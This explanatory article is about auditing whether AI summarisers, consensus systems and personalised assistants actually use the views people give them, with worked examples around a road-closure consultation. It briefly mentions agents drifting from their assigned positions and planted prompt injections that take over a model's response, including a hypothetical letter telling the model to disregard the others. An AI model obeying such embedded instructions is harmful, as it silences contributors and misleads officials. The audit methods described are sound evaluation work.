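# Testing whether an AI system uses the views people give it or falls back on defaults

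## What it means for a system to use the views it is given

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write text in response to a prompt, now do a fair amount of work speaking for other people. They summarise replies to public consultations, draft statements that a divided group might accept, answer in place of particular individuals, and tailor advice to the person asking. In each case, people supply their views and the system should base its text on them. Researchers and officials have several ways to test whether it does, but they disagree about which tests would settle the question.

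Suppose a council asks residents whether it should close Mill Lane, the road past the primary school, to cars at drop-off time. Several hundred people write in, and an officer passes their letters to a model, which returns a summary saying that residents broadly support the closure for safety reasons and ask that people who need access keep it. The model would write much the same summary if the officer had sent the question without the letters, because people make similar arguments about traffic near schools in most towns, and a model's training text contains many of them. The officer cannot tell from the summary whether the model used the letters.

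Councils already work in roughly this way. The London borough of Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents on its local plan, the document that sets the rules for new building, and had three months to process them and revise the plan. It tried PlanAI, a summarising tool from planners in Greater Cambridge and the University of Liverpool, which in its first trial had cut the analysis of responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the UK housing ministry's account of the pilot in Greenwich and four other authorities, also reports that the tool attached some Greenwich comments to the wrong policies and that some thematic reports at first did not show how many people had raised each issue. *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, reports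 that when staff in Lambeth, another London borough, pasted responses into a chatbot, it assigned themes inconsistently from one query to the next and omitted some responses. Cost still explains much of the appeal. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a UK government page about a similar tool named Consult, puts manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation.

### Four kinds of system, one notation

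PlanAI and Consult summarise many submissions. A second kind of system writes consensus statements for a group. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the opinions and ratings of small groups of people in the UK to produce statements likely to win a group's agreement on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A third kind, the simulated representative, stands in for one person. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried a system with 746 people in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. A fourth kind, the personalised assistant, answers a user's requests using a stored profile or past conversations.

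The person whose opinion, submission, speech or profile goes into the system is the contributor. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study that tested summarisers on 3,000 opinions from US participants, supplies a notation that stretches to cover all four kinds:

S = M(q, O)

Here q is the question, O = {o₁, …, oₙ} is the set of contributions, M is the system and S is the output text. In a consultation, O may hold thousands of letters, while for a simulated representative it may hold a single interview. For an assistant, q is the user's request and O is the profile. M should cover everything between input and output, including the instructions to the model and any later step that ranks or edits drafts, because a contribution can be lost at any of these stages.

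The default output is what the system would produce without the contributors' own words. It can be M(q), the output from the question alone, or M(q, g), where g is a group label such as "shopkeeper, 58, votes Conservative". *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the first form, a condition called GPT-Blind in which the model writes a consensus statement given only the topic. Chooi and colleagues also generated statements in a way similar to the second form, by drawing the characteristics of a random voter and asking an LLM to answer from that voter's perspective. This was fine for their purpose, which was to obtain a wide range of statements. It becomes a problem when a system that claims to speak for a particular shopkeeper returns what 58-year-old shopkeepers tend to think.

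An agent can also start with the views it was given and later fall back on defaults. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents assigned distinct political positions drifted during a debate towards the underlying model's existing leanings. A test therefore needs to check whether the agent keeps using the interview, as well as whether it received it.

### Dependence, fidelity and endorsement

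Saying that a system "used" people's views can mean at least three things. Input dependence means that changing the contributions changes the output more than rerunning the system on the same contributions does. Representational fidelity is how accurately and completely the output conveys what contributors said, both as a group and individually. Endorsement is a contributor's rating of how much they agree with the output.

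A simplified version of the Mill Lane consultation has three residents. Asha wants the closure as long as the number 12 bus can still get through. Ben opposes it because his bakery takes deliveries at half past eight. Carol wants it because a car nearly hit her son there in March. A system might return any of the following three summaries.

| Summary | Does it change with the letters? | Does it convey them? | Would the three agree with it? |
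|---|---|---|---|
| Residents broadly support the closure for safety reasons, and ask that people who need access keep it. | No: the system returns it whatever the letters contain | Fairly well, by luck | Probably |
| Residents want speed humps in place of a closure, so that the bus and morning deliveries can get through. | Yes | No: nobody asked for humps, and two people wanted the closure | Quite possibly |
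| Two residents back the closure, one of them only if the number 12 bus can pass; a baker opposes it because of his deliveries. | Yes | Yes, apart from Carol's reason | As a record, yes; it proposes nothing |

The access summary is the default, and it happens to suit these residents. Two of the three support the closure, one of them for safety, and "people who need access" is vague enough to cover both a bus and a bread van, so even Ben might rate it fairly well. If three opponents of the closure had written in, the system would have returned the same sentence, and it would have been false. The speed-hump summary does depend on what Ben wrote, because removing his letter removes the deliveries from the text, but it credits the group with a plan that none of them proposed. They may like the plan when they see it, but the council would then learn something about speed humps and very little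 about whether anyone's letter had an effect.

One of these properties can hold without the others because they belong to different things. Fidelity is a relation between one set of contributions and one output, and a careful reader who has both can judge it. Dependence belongs to the system M and concerns what M would have produced from other contributions, so reading the actual output cannot establish it. An output that looks like the default does not show that the system ignored its input, because if residents hold the usual opinions, a system that makes full use of their letters will return the usual summary. Endorsement is a relation between an output and a person, who may never have seen the other letters and may have changed their mind since writing their own.

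An example that Bakker and colleagues chose at random from statements on divisive questions shows how hard it is to tell by eye whether a model has used participants' views or its defaults. Three participants gave their views on whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One said yes, citing pollution, fuel efficiency and road deaths. Another would keep the higher limits but reduce some in built-up areas and enforce them better. The third thought the limits mainly fine and approved of lower ones around schools and parks. According to the model's statement, current limits were appropriate, enforcement should be stricter near schools and other places with many pedestrians, and people should be educated about the effects of fast driving on fuel efficiency and pollution. No participant had mentioned education. The points about pollution and fuel seem to come from the participant who wanted lower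 limits, though the statement omits that demand. But they might equally have come from the question, since a model could be expected to mention them when discussing speed limits even if it had no participants' views.

Dropping a demand is easier to excuse in a consensus statement, which has to use words that the group will accept, than in a summary of a consultation. Fidelity therefore has to be judged against the task, and it includes completeness as well as truth. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, points out that a summary can be fluent and free of invented facts and still leave out minority opinions.

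### Tools for telling them apart

Dependence concerns what would have happened with different input, so the direct way to test it is to change the input. An ablation removes one part of the input or of the system to see what that part contributed. An exclusion test is an ablation that removes a contributor's opinion and measures the effect on the output or on that person's rating of it. Bakker and colleagues ran one by silently leaving out some group members' opinions. A counterfactual swap replaces one contributor's input with another's, or with its opposite, and holds everything else fixed.

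Swapping a user's profile for a wrong one can reveal effects that removing it misses. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, compared answers written with and without a user's profile. An evaluator who had not seen the profile preferred the profile-free answer in 62.5% of comparisons, but this fell to 54.8% when the evaluator saw the true profile. Showing a scrambled profile instead removed only 57% of that shift. The remaining 43% cannot be due to a match with the user. If the experiment had only added or removed the profile, the whole shift would have looked like personalisation. This result concerns the evaluator's use of the profile, but tests of the assistant can be misread in the same way. Researchers must also choose how closely the replacement resembles the original. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a graded series, from another user's record with similar content,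 to a random user's record, to a swap of the whole profile.

All such comparisons need a noise floor, which is the difference between outputs when the system runs repeatedly on identical input. LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so two summaries of the same letters will differ somewhat. If d(S, S′) measures the difference between two outputs, O is the full set of contributions, and O₋ᵢ is that set without person i's contribution, then the output depends on that contribution only if d is larger, on average, between a run on O and a run on O₋ᵢ than between two runs on O. One run on each input is not enough to test this. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* ran every model three times on each set of opinions.

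Even if changing the views in the input alters the output more than a rerun does, this may not show that the system uses those views. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that hardly anything changed between reruns with fixed settings, while rewording a prompt without changing its meaning produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times larger. Their tasks were not summaries of opinion, but the same problem arises here because replacing Ben's letter changes the wording of the input as well as the views in it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. This is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender, because paraphrasing one sentence of the question changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, and chance could explain the difference between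 the two rates. They propose comparing any targeted edit with a paraphrase of about the same size. For Mill Lane, this would mean rewriting Ben's letter to make the same objection in other words, then checking whether Ben's absence changes the summary more than the rewrite does.

To measure d or fidelity, researchers often turn texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In consultations, a coverage score is the similarity between one contribution and the closest sentence of the summary. However, embedding similarity partly reflects shared topic and vocabulary. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, give the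 example of a person who wants something to be legal and religion kept out of politics. A standard embedding model gave that person's statement a similarity of 0.87 with a near-copy that reversed the stance, and 0.82 with the same opinion in different words. A summary could therefore contradict a resident's view and still get a high coverage score for it.

Measuring endorsement requires ratings, generally on a Likert scale, which is a set of ordered options such as strong disagreement to strong agreement. Bakker and colleagues used a seven-point scale and had participants rate every statement twice to check whether their answers were consistent. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave a range of LLMs the same instructions and items as its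 human annotators. The correlation between the two sets of judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation, never exceeded 0.4. An LLM judge's score is therefore a rather weak guide to what the people concerned would say, and it should not be called endorsement, which only a contributor can give.

### Four views of the evidence

People who study or run these systems disagree about which evidence should count most. Some would withhold or swap contributions and check whether the output changes by more than noise. Others compare the output with the input and measure how much of each contribution got through, as Mahajan did for Canada's national consultation on AI. Others would leave the judgment to the people represented, who might rate a finished statement or, as MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes in Greater Cambridge, amend the summary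 of their own comment before it goes to the council. Administrators may instead use trained human analysts as the standard, so that a tool passes if its themes and summaries agree with those that officers would have drawn from the same responses.

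## The experimental view: leave an opinion out and see what changes

A group may like a statement because the system used what the members wrote, or because most people like statements of that kind. Bakker and colleagues raise this doubt about their own system, whose statements participants had rated highly. An experiment can separate the two explanations by leaving out one person's opinion. That person should like the statement less than the others do if the system tailors its statements to the opinions it receives, and just as much if the statement merely has general appeal.

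*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between corroboration and contribution. A source corroborates a sentence if it supports or implies the sentence, and contributes to the sentence if it caused the model to write it. Ben's letter corroborates a line about morning deliveries even if the model would have written that line about any street with shops. If the model misreads Asha's letter and reports that she wants the bus rerouted, her letter has contributed to a sentence it does not corroborate. Contribution is a form of input dependence, so testing for it means changing the letters.

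An alternative to removing sources is to look inside the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with attention weights, which show roughly how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. The weights identified the important sources almost as well as their own method did in Llama-3-8B, but poorly in Phi-3-mini. Embedding similarity between source and sentence also did worse than their method. To compare the methods, they removed the sources that each one ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the original response fell, so removal was still the standard for judging the alternatives.

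### How the consensus system works

Bakker and colleagues tested a system that uses people's opinions at two points. Members of a group of four or five had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words on a question. The system first put the question and their opinions into a prompt for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers had fine-tuned Chinchilla on consensus statements that earlier participants had rated as well written. The model generated 16 candidate statements, with the opinions randomly reordered in the prompt each time.

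A second model, the reward model, then scored the candidates. Its input was the question, one candidate and one person's opinion, and its score predicted how much that person would agree with the candidate. The researchers had trained it on pairs of statements that the same participant had rated differently, to predict which one a person with a given opinion would prefer. For a group of five, it scored every candidate five times, once for each member.

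A welfare function, which is a rule for turning several people's scores into one score for the group, combined the results. With uᵢ as the predicted agreement of person i and n as the number of people, the rule was

W_α = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the rule gives to the least satisfied member. At α = 0 the rule is the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score in the group. (At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the rule is the geometric mean.) Suppose one candidate for Mill Lane has predicted scores of 6 for Asha, 6 for Carol and 3 for Ben, and another has 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.67, but its lowest score is 3, while the second's is 4. The main version of the system returned the candidate with the highest average. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared different values of α and found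 no reliable difference in participants' ratings.

An opinion can therefore affect the result by shaping the drafts or by influencing which one is selected. Even if Chinchilla had written 16 generic statements without using the opinions, the reward model could still have picked the one that suited this group best. The output would then depend on the opinions even though they hadn't affected the wording of any draft.

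### The opinion-exclusion experiment

In the main evaluation, each group had five members, but the system built some statements from only three or four of their opinions, without the members being told. All five members rated each statement. For each statement built this way, Bakker and colleagues took the median agreement of the members whose opinions the system had received and subtracted the median agreement of the members left out. The average gap was 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.73.

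This design is strong because both sets of people rated the same text. If a statement is popular because it is sensible or well phrased, it is popular with both sets, so the subtraction removes the effect of its general appeal.

Participants also rated how well written each statement was, regardless of whether they agreed with it. The gap in these quality ratings was 0.10, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, and the difference between the agreement gap and the quality gap was statistically reliable (p = 0.0036). If the excluded members had been harsher or more careless raters, they should have rated the writing lower too, but they rated it about the same and disagreed more with the content. Bakker and colleagues suspect that people partly use "quality" to mean agreement, which would have made the two gaps more similar and, if anything, weakened the result.

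The 0.47 drop for excluded members is just under half a step on the scale, where 4 is neutral, 5 is "somewhat agree" and 6 is "agree". The paper charts the distribution of ratings but doesn't give the average, so the share of agreement lost can only be estimated. If included members averaged between 5 and 6, exclusion removed between about a quarter and a half of their agreement above neutral. Excluded members would still have averaged near or above "somewhat agree", so much of their agreement must have come from something other than their own opinion.

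Some of it probably came from other members who shared the excluded person's view. On about half of the questions groups discussed, every member with a view was on the same side beforehand. When five people agree, leaving one out removes little because the other four have already supplied most of what that person would add. The 0.47 therefore averages people who lost almost nothing by being excluded with others who may have lost a lot, and a lone dissenter's loss could be well above it.

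An example in the appendix shows how unevenly a statement can depend on the opinions in a group. Five participants wrote about whether the government should subsidise house prices. The system's statement opens with a sentence in favour, then reproduces one participant's entire opinion word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". Here, reading the statement is enough to show that the system used that opinion. It doesn't show whether the other four opinions, one of them flatly against subsidies, made any difference. To find out, one would have to remove each in turn. If the system often copied like this, the gap might be largely due to one participant in each group being delighted to see their own opinion repeated, although the use of medians limits how far a single rating can move it.

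### The condition with no opinions

A fuller experiment would also have the model write a statement from the question alone. Bakker and colleagues compared their system with three simpler versions, but all three received the participants' opinions. Even the most basic prompt in their supplement lists the opinions after the question. Their experiment therefore has no default output to compare against.

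This limits what 0.47 can show. Write A(q, O) for person i's agreement with a statement built from everyone's opinions, A(q, O₋ᵢ) for one built without theirs, and A(q) for one built from the question alone. Then

A(q, O) − A(q) = [A(q, O) − A(q, O₋ᵢ)] + [A(q, O₋ᵢ) − A(q)]

The exclusion test estimates the first bracket, the effect of a person's own opinion. Nobody measured the second bracket, the effect of the rest of the group's opinions on that person's agreement. For example, suppose people rate the full statement 5.5 and the one without their opinion 5.0. If they would rate the question-only statement 4.9, the other members' opinions hardly helped, and a council could have had most of the agreement without consulting anyone. If they would rate it 3.5, the other members' opinions raised agreement by 1.5 points. An exclusion gap of about half a point fits both cases. A control like GPT-Blind,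 the topic-only condition of Chooi and colleagues, would distinguish them.

### The critique-exclusion experiment

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to this system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It also uses two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, one to write candidates and one to predict each member's preferences. Instead of taking an average, it turns the predicted preferences into rankings and picks the winner in a simulated election, using a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

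The larger change is a second round. Members rank the first statements, receive the winning statement and write private critiques of it. The system then produces revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and that winning statement. Across three sets of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time.

Those percentages do not establish that the critiques had any effect. People might prefer the revised statement because it came later, or because they wanted their work criticising the first one to have been worthwhile. Tessler and colleagues therefore recruited another 245 people in 50 groups, who wrote critiques as before, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the system, one that had seen the critiques and one that had not. Because everyone had written critiques, the effort of doing so could not favour either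 version's statements.

The groups preferred the statements that drew on the critiques, and the result held after the researchers controlled for length. The estimated effect was 0.34 (standard error 0.12). If that figure is on the log-odds scale, as in the paper's comparison of AI and human statements, a typical participant would choose the statement that drew on the critiques about 58% of the time, compared with 64% to 68% in the original comparison. The participants and the task differed somewhat, but the drop is what we would expect if timing and effort explained part of the earlier preference.

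This experiment withheld every member's critique at once, so it shows that the critiques together made a difference, but not that the system used any particular person's. Both versions also had the original opinions, and the article describes no condition in which the system had only the question.

Both experiments are now dated. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and its short prompt was one reason for keeping groups to four or five people. Tessler and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model that they had only prompted, so results of this kind depend on a system and its training as much as on the generation of the model. A summariser built on a 2026 model may have an exclusion gap other than 0.47, or none, and whoever runs it would have to test it to find out.

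### A protocol for testing a system in use

To test whether its summariser uses Ben's letter, the council can generate ten summaries from all the letters and ten from all the letters except his. The test need not harm Ben, because the council can publish a summary generated from the full set. It should shuffle the letters before each run, because models can give extra weight to text near the beginning or end of their input. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind AI search answers, shuffles those sources for the same reason.

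Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, supply a suitable test. They measure how similar repeated outputs are to one another, then how similar they are to the outputs from the changed input, and compare the two sets of similarities. A simplified version of their statistic, using the distance d between two summaries, is

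T = (average d between the two piles) − (average d within each pile)

The second term, the average difference between summaries from the same pile, is the noise floor. Suppose pairs of summaries from the same pile differ by 0.10 on average and pairs from different piles differ by 0.16. Then T = 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06.

To judge whether 0.06 is more than luck, the council mixes the 20 summaries together, deals them at random into two piles of ten, and works out T again. It repeats this 999 times. If Ben's letter makes no difference, the original division into piles was no more special than the random ones, and many random deals should give a T at least as large. Suppose 12 of them do. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the letter has no effect, is

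p = (1 + 12) / (1 + 999) = 0.013

This procedure, a permutation test, needs no further calls to the model because it only reshuffles summaries the council already has. The council must shuffle the summaries rather than shuffling the 190 distances between them separately, because each summary appears in 19 distances, which rise and fall together. A third pile of ten summaries, written with Ben's letter reworded, would add the paraphrase check that Yang and colleagues propose.

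Testing many residents raises the chance of a false alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With three residents the threshold becomes 0.017, and Ben's 0.013 still passes. With 600 respondents, as in Greenwich, it becomes about 0.00008. The test could not reach that threshold with 999 random deals, which can't give a p-value below 0.001. The council would need at least 11,999 deals for each person, which take little computation, but also 6,010 summaries of the whole consultation, which take much more. It would be better to test perhaps 30 respondents chosen at random.

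A test that detects no change is weak evidence that the system ignored someone. Rauba and colleagues found that changes were harder to detect when the input was longer, so the effect of one letter among hundreds may be hard to find. In one trial, they asked GPT-4 a healthcare question and told it to play various roles. Its answers shifted detectably when it played a comedian but not when it played a child, even though one would expect a child's medical advice to be distinctive. The same trial shows why the noise floor is necessary. Telling GPT-4 to act as a medical practitioner gave an effect size of 0.25, which the test could not distinguish from chance. The comedian role's effect size was detectable but only slightly larger, at 0.32.

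A significant T shows that the text changed, but not in which direction. Residents' ratings can show the direction. Suppose the council forms three panels of five people, draws lots to decide whose opinion to leave out of each panel's statement, and asks all five members to rate how much they agree with it.

| Panel | Rating by the member left out | Ratings by the other four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
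| First | 3 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 2.5 |
| Second | 4 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2.0 |
| Third | 5 | 4, 6, 6, 7 | 0.75 |

The average gap is 1.75. The lots could have fallen in 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 equally likely ways, and if being left out has no effect on anyone's rating, the ratings would have been the same in every case. The average gap grows as the ratings of the members left out fall, so it is at least 1.75 whenever those ratings add up to 12 or less. Three of the 125 draws meet this condition: 3, 4 and 5 (the actual draw); 3, 4 and 4; and 3, 5 and 4. The p-value is therefore 3/125, or 0.024. The council should run the same calculation on ratings of writing quality, where it would hope to find no gap.

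This reasoning holds only if the lottery decides whose opinion is left out. On the platform Bakker and colleagues used, anyone who ran out of time had their opinion dropped from the prompt. If a researcher counted those people as excluded, the comparison would partly be between slow writers and quick ones.

### When two people say the same thing

Leave-one-out tests, which remove one contributor at a time, have a well-known weakness when two contributors make the same point. Suppose Carol and her neighbour Dev both write letters describing the car that nearly hit Carol's son, and the summary mentions the incident. If either letter is removed, the summary still mentions the incident because of the other. Each letter therefore gets a score of zero, although removing both would make the incident disappear from the summary.

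Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, give an equivalent example with two identical documents and a worthless third one. Leave-one-out rates all three at zero, and a platform that discarded documents on that basis would be left with nothing. They prefer the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for sharing out what a group achieves together. Let N be the set of n contributors and v(T) the value of the output that the system produces from a subset T of them. Contributor i's share is

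φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ], summed over every subset T of N that leaves out i

A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount their letter adds to v when the letters arrive one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Here v is 1 if the summary mentions the incident and 0 if it does not. Carol and Dev both mention the incident, so whichever of their letters arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½. Ben does not mention the incident, so his letter adds nothing in any order and his value is 0.

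Leave-one-out can also fail when there are no duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes an example without redundancy, in which three AI agents worked on a task together. The reference calculation credited them with 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. It missed the first agent's contribution, which depended on its combination with the others. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines tests that cover up part of a document and check whether a model's answer changes. It applied an existing procedure of this kind to 145 questions. The procedure kept 68% of those whose answer appeared once in the document, but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. Consultations are full of people making the same point, so testers should expect duplicates to cause problems in nearly every one.

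Still, a zero correctly shows that the council would have read the same summary if Carol had not written, though it does not show that the system ignored her. Similarly, a vote for the winner of a lopsided election is counted even though the result would have been the same without it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan want to pay people for what their documents add, and for that purpose a zero for both writers is plainly unfair. For an audit of a consultation, a positive leave-one-out result is useful, but a zero is uninformative when other people share the person's view.

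Shapley values take a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a separate output for every non-empty subset of contributors. For n contributors that is 2ⁿ − 1 outputs, or 31 for a group of five and 255 for the eight product reviews in each of Ye and Yoganarasimhan's test cases. For 600 respondents the number has 181 digits. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the work by using embeddings to group similar documents, calculating a Shapley value for each group and dividing it equally among the members. On reviews of 24 Amazon products, this reached a given accuracy with far fewer summaries than the standard approximations needed. A council should be wary of copying the method directly, because Blair and colleagues showed that embeddings can place a statement very close to its opposite. Ben might then have to share his credit with someone who used his words to argue for the closure.

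*llmSHAP* (2025) also points out that some of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive can fail when the model's output varies randomly from run to run. Two identical letters may then get different scores only because the model was run again. Averaging several runs for each subset, or storing each subset's result and reusing it, reduces the problem, but the tester will still have some noise to report.

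### Removing many contributions at random

An approach that takes less computation is to remove about half of the input at random, many times, and work out statistically which parts mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the input into sources, usually sentences, and draw random subsets in which each source has a 50% chance of being kept. For each subset, they calculate the probability that the model would give its original response from those sources alone. They then fit a linear equation that predicts this probability, on a logarithmic scale, from which sources were present, and each source's weight in the equation is its score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one sentence of output depends on only a few sources. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98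 sentences.

Random removal handles Carol's and Dev's letters rather well. In a quarter of the runs both letters are missing, and the summary leaves out the incident. When Carol's letter is present, the summary always mentions the incident. When hers is absent, the summary mentions it half the time, because Dev's letter is still there in half of those runs. The difference is ½, the same as her Shapley value. *One Fact, Many Places* found this pattern in practice when it applied the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues to documents with repeated facts. The copies shared the credit, and together they received about as much as a fact that appeared once.

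The method's scores no longer agree with Shapley values when many people make the same point. If m residents report the incident, one resident's letter makes a difference only when all the others are missing, which happens with probability (½)^(m−1), or 1 in 512 for ten residents. On this all-or-nothing measure, each of the ten would score about 0.002 and all ten together about 0.02, even though the item is in the summary only because they wrote. Their Shapley values would be 1/10 each. Shapley values give each subset size equal weight, whereas keeping each letter on a coin toss almost never produces a small subset of a large consultation. A tester can correct for this by making some runs with only a few letters, or by removing at once all the letters that make a given point.

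LASSO's assumption that only a few letters matter also suits some sentences better than others. A line about a baker's deliveries may well rest on one letter, but "Residents broadly support the closure" rests a little on every letter in favour, and LASSO could give most of those letters a score of zero. The method also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which a council using a chatbot will often be unable to get. The council would then have to generate a new summary for every subset and score each for whether it makes the point in question, which takes longer and brings the noise back.

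Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, partly by using a smaller model in place of the one under test, though the scores become less faithful as the substitute gets smaller. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once with a mathematical guarantee. Neither method helps with Carol and Dev, because their true leave-one-out scores are zero. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared leave-one-out with Shapley values for selecting useful passages, and found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited and Shapley values more accurate.

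*MaxShapley* tested its approach with more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano. It reduces the computation needed by assuming that, on each point, a set of sources is worth as much as the best source in it, which fits Carol and Dev exactly. It also found that several rival methods gave small positive scores to irrelevant sources even with the models' randomness at the minimum, and it set those methods' scores below 0.05 to zero. All of these studies removed documents or passages from the input. Their methods are straightforward to apply to opinions in principle, but the scores measure a passage's influence, and a passage can be influential for the wrong reasons. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in a model's input to take over its response, and when these succeeded, their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.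 By the same measure, if a letter told the council's model to disregard all the other letters and the model obeyed, that letter would probably outscore anything Asha, Ben or Carol wrote.

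## The experimental view: swap one person for another

Removing a letter shows whether it influenced the summary, but not whether the summary represents its writer accurately. A counterfactual swap, which replaces the letter with another person's, comes closer to testing this because it also shows whether the summary changes to fit the new person. For Mill Lane, the council could replace Ben's letter with one from Farida, who runs the café next to his bakery, and see whether the deliveries disappear from the summary and Farida's concerns appear in it. Her letter would be of roughly the same length and kind as Ben's, so the swap wouldn't shorten the input as removing his letter would.

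Testers can replace everything the system knows about a person, reverse one opinion in an otherwise unchanged profile, or change a single attribute such as job or gender. Replacing everything tends to have a large effect with many possible causes. A narrower change makes the cause clearer, but its effect may be too small to detect.

### Scoring the fit

Suppose the council gives each resident an agent that interviews them and writes a statement on their behalf. Asha, Ben and Carol then each rate all three statements from 1 to 7 for how well the statement expresses the rater's own view.

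| Statement written for | Asha's rating | Ben's rating | Carol's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Carol | 5 | 2 | 6 |

If F(i, j) is how well the statement for person i fits person j, the own-minus-other score for person i is

Gᵢ = F(i, i) − (average of F(i, j) over everyone else)

Ben's score is 6 − (3 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Asha's is 2 and Carol's is 2.5, so the average is 2.67. Suppose instead that the agents ignore the interviews and all return the same agreeable statement, which the residents rate 5, 4 and 5. The ratings are decent, but the average own-minus-other score is zero because the statement fits strangers as well as the people it is meant to represent.

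The individual scores are less reliable than the average. When the statements are identical, Ben gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the others get 0.5 each, only because Ben likes the statement less. A better way to judge one person's agent is to compare that person's rating of their own statement with their ratings of the statements for others. This gives all three residents zero when the statements are identical, and over a full table it gives the same average as the other version.

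F does not have to be a rating. *Less Is Personal* measures how probable a reference answer becomes when the model has a given profile. It replaces one record in the profile with matched records from K other users, leaves the rest alone, and calculates

ρ = [gain from own record]₊ − (1/K) Σ [gain from each stranger's record]₊

where [ ]₊ turns negative gains into zero. If Ben's record adds 0.30 to the logarithm of the probability and three strangers' records add 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05, then ρ = 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.20. The subtraction is needed because anybody's record can help by showing the model what an answer to this sort of task looks like.

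The method gives this credit only if the whole profile does better than no profile. Otherwise a harmful profile could score well because strangers' records did even more harm. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommender systems, makes the same two comparisons. Its "utility gap" is how much better a system does with individual settings than with one setting for everybody, and its "identifiability gap" is how much better it does with a user's own settings than with those of another, equally active user. A positive identifiability gap does not guarantee a positive utility gap, because Ben's own settings may serve him better than another user's but still worse than the default.

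An average can also hide large differences between people. In *UXBench Pro*, a genuine match between user and profile explained 66% of the profile's effect on the evaluator for expressive users, but only 34% for users who said little.

### Replacing the whole profile

Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, swapped profiles among 41 active members of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They personalised the model to each member with a written summary and an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on that member's past activity. The model then had to identify the reply that had persuaded the poster. With the right member's data, Llama 3.1 8B ranked that reply first 22.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% without personalisation.

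Zhang and colleagues then replaced a member's summary and adapter with another member's. They ranked the possible replacements by how similar their posts were to the original member's, and tested the first, third, fifth, tenth and twentieth most similar, as well as the tenth-least and least similar. Performance fell with every replacement, but it fell more when the replacement was similar to the original member than when the two were less alike.

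Their explanation is that people who post about the same things may find different replies convincing, so a similar member's profile leads the model to confidently apply the wrong preferences. A very different member's preferences have little bearing on the post, so the model falls back on general knowledge. This is plausible, but 133 test questions are weak evidence for it.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, found the opposite order on another task. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. They changed the history while keeping the model fixed, and also trained a separate model without histories.

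| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles to match the user's in category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in the model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
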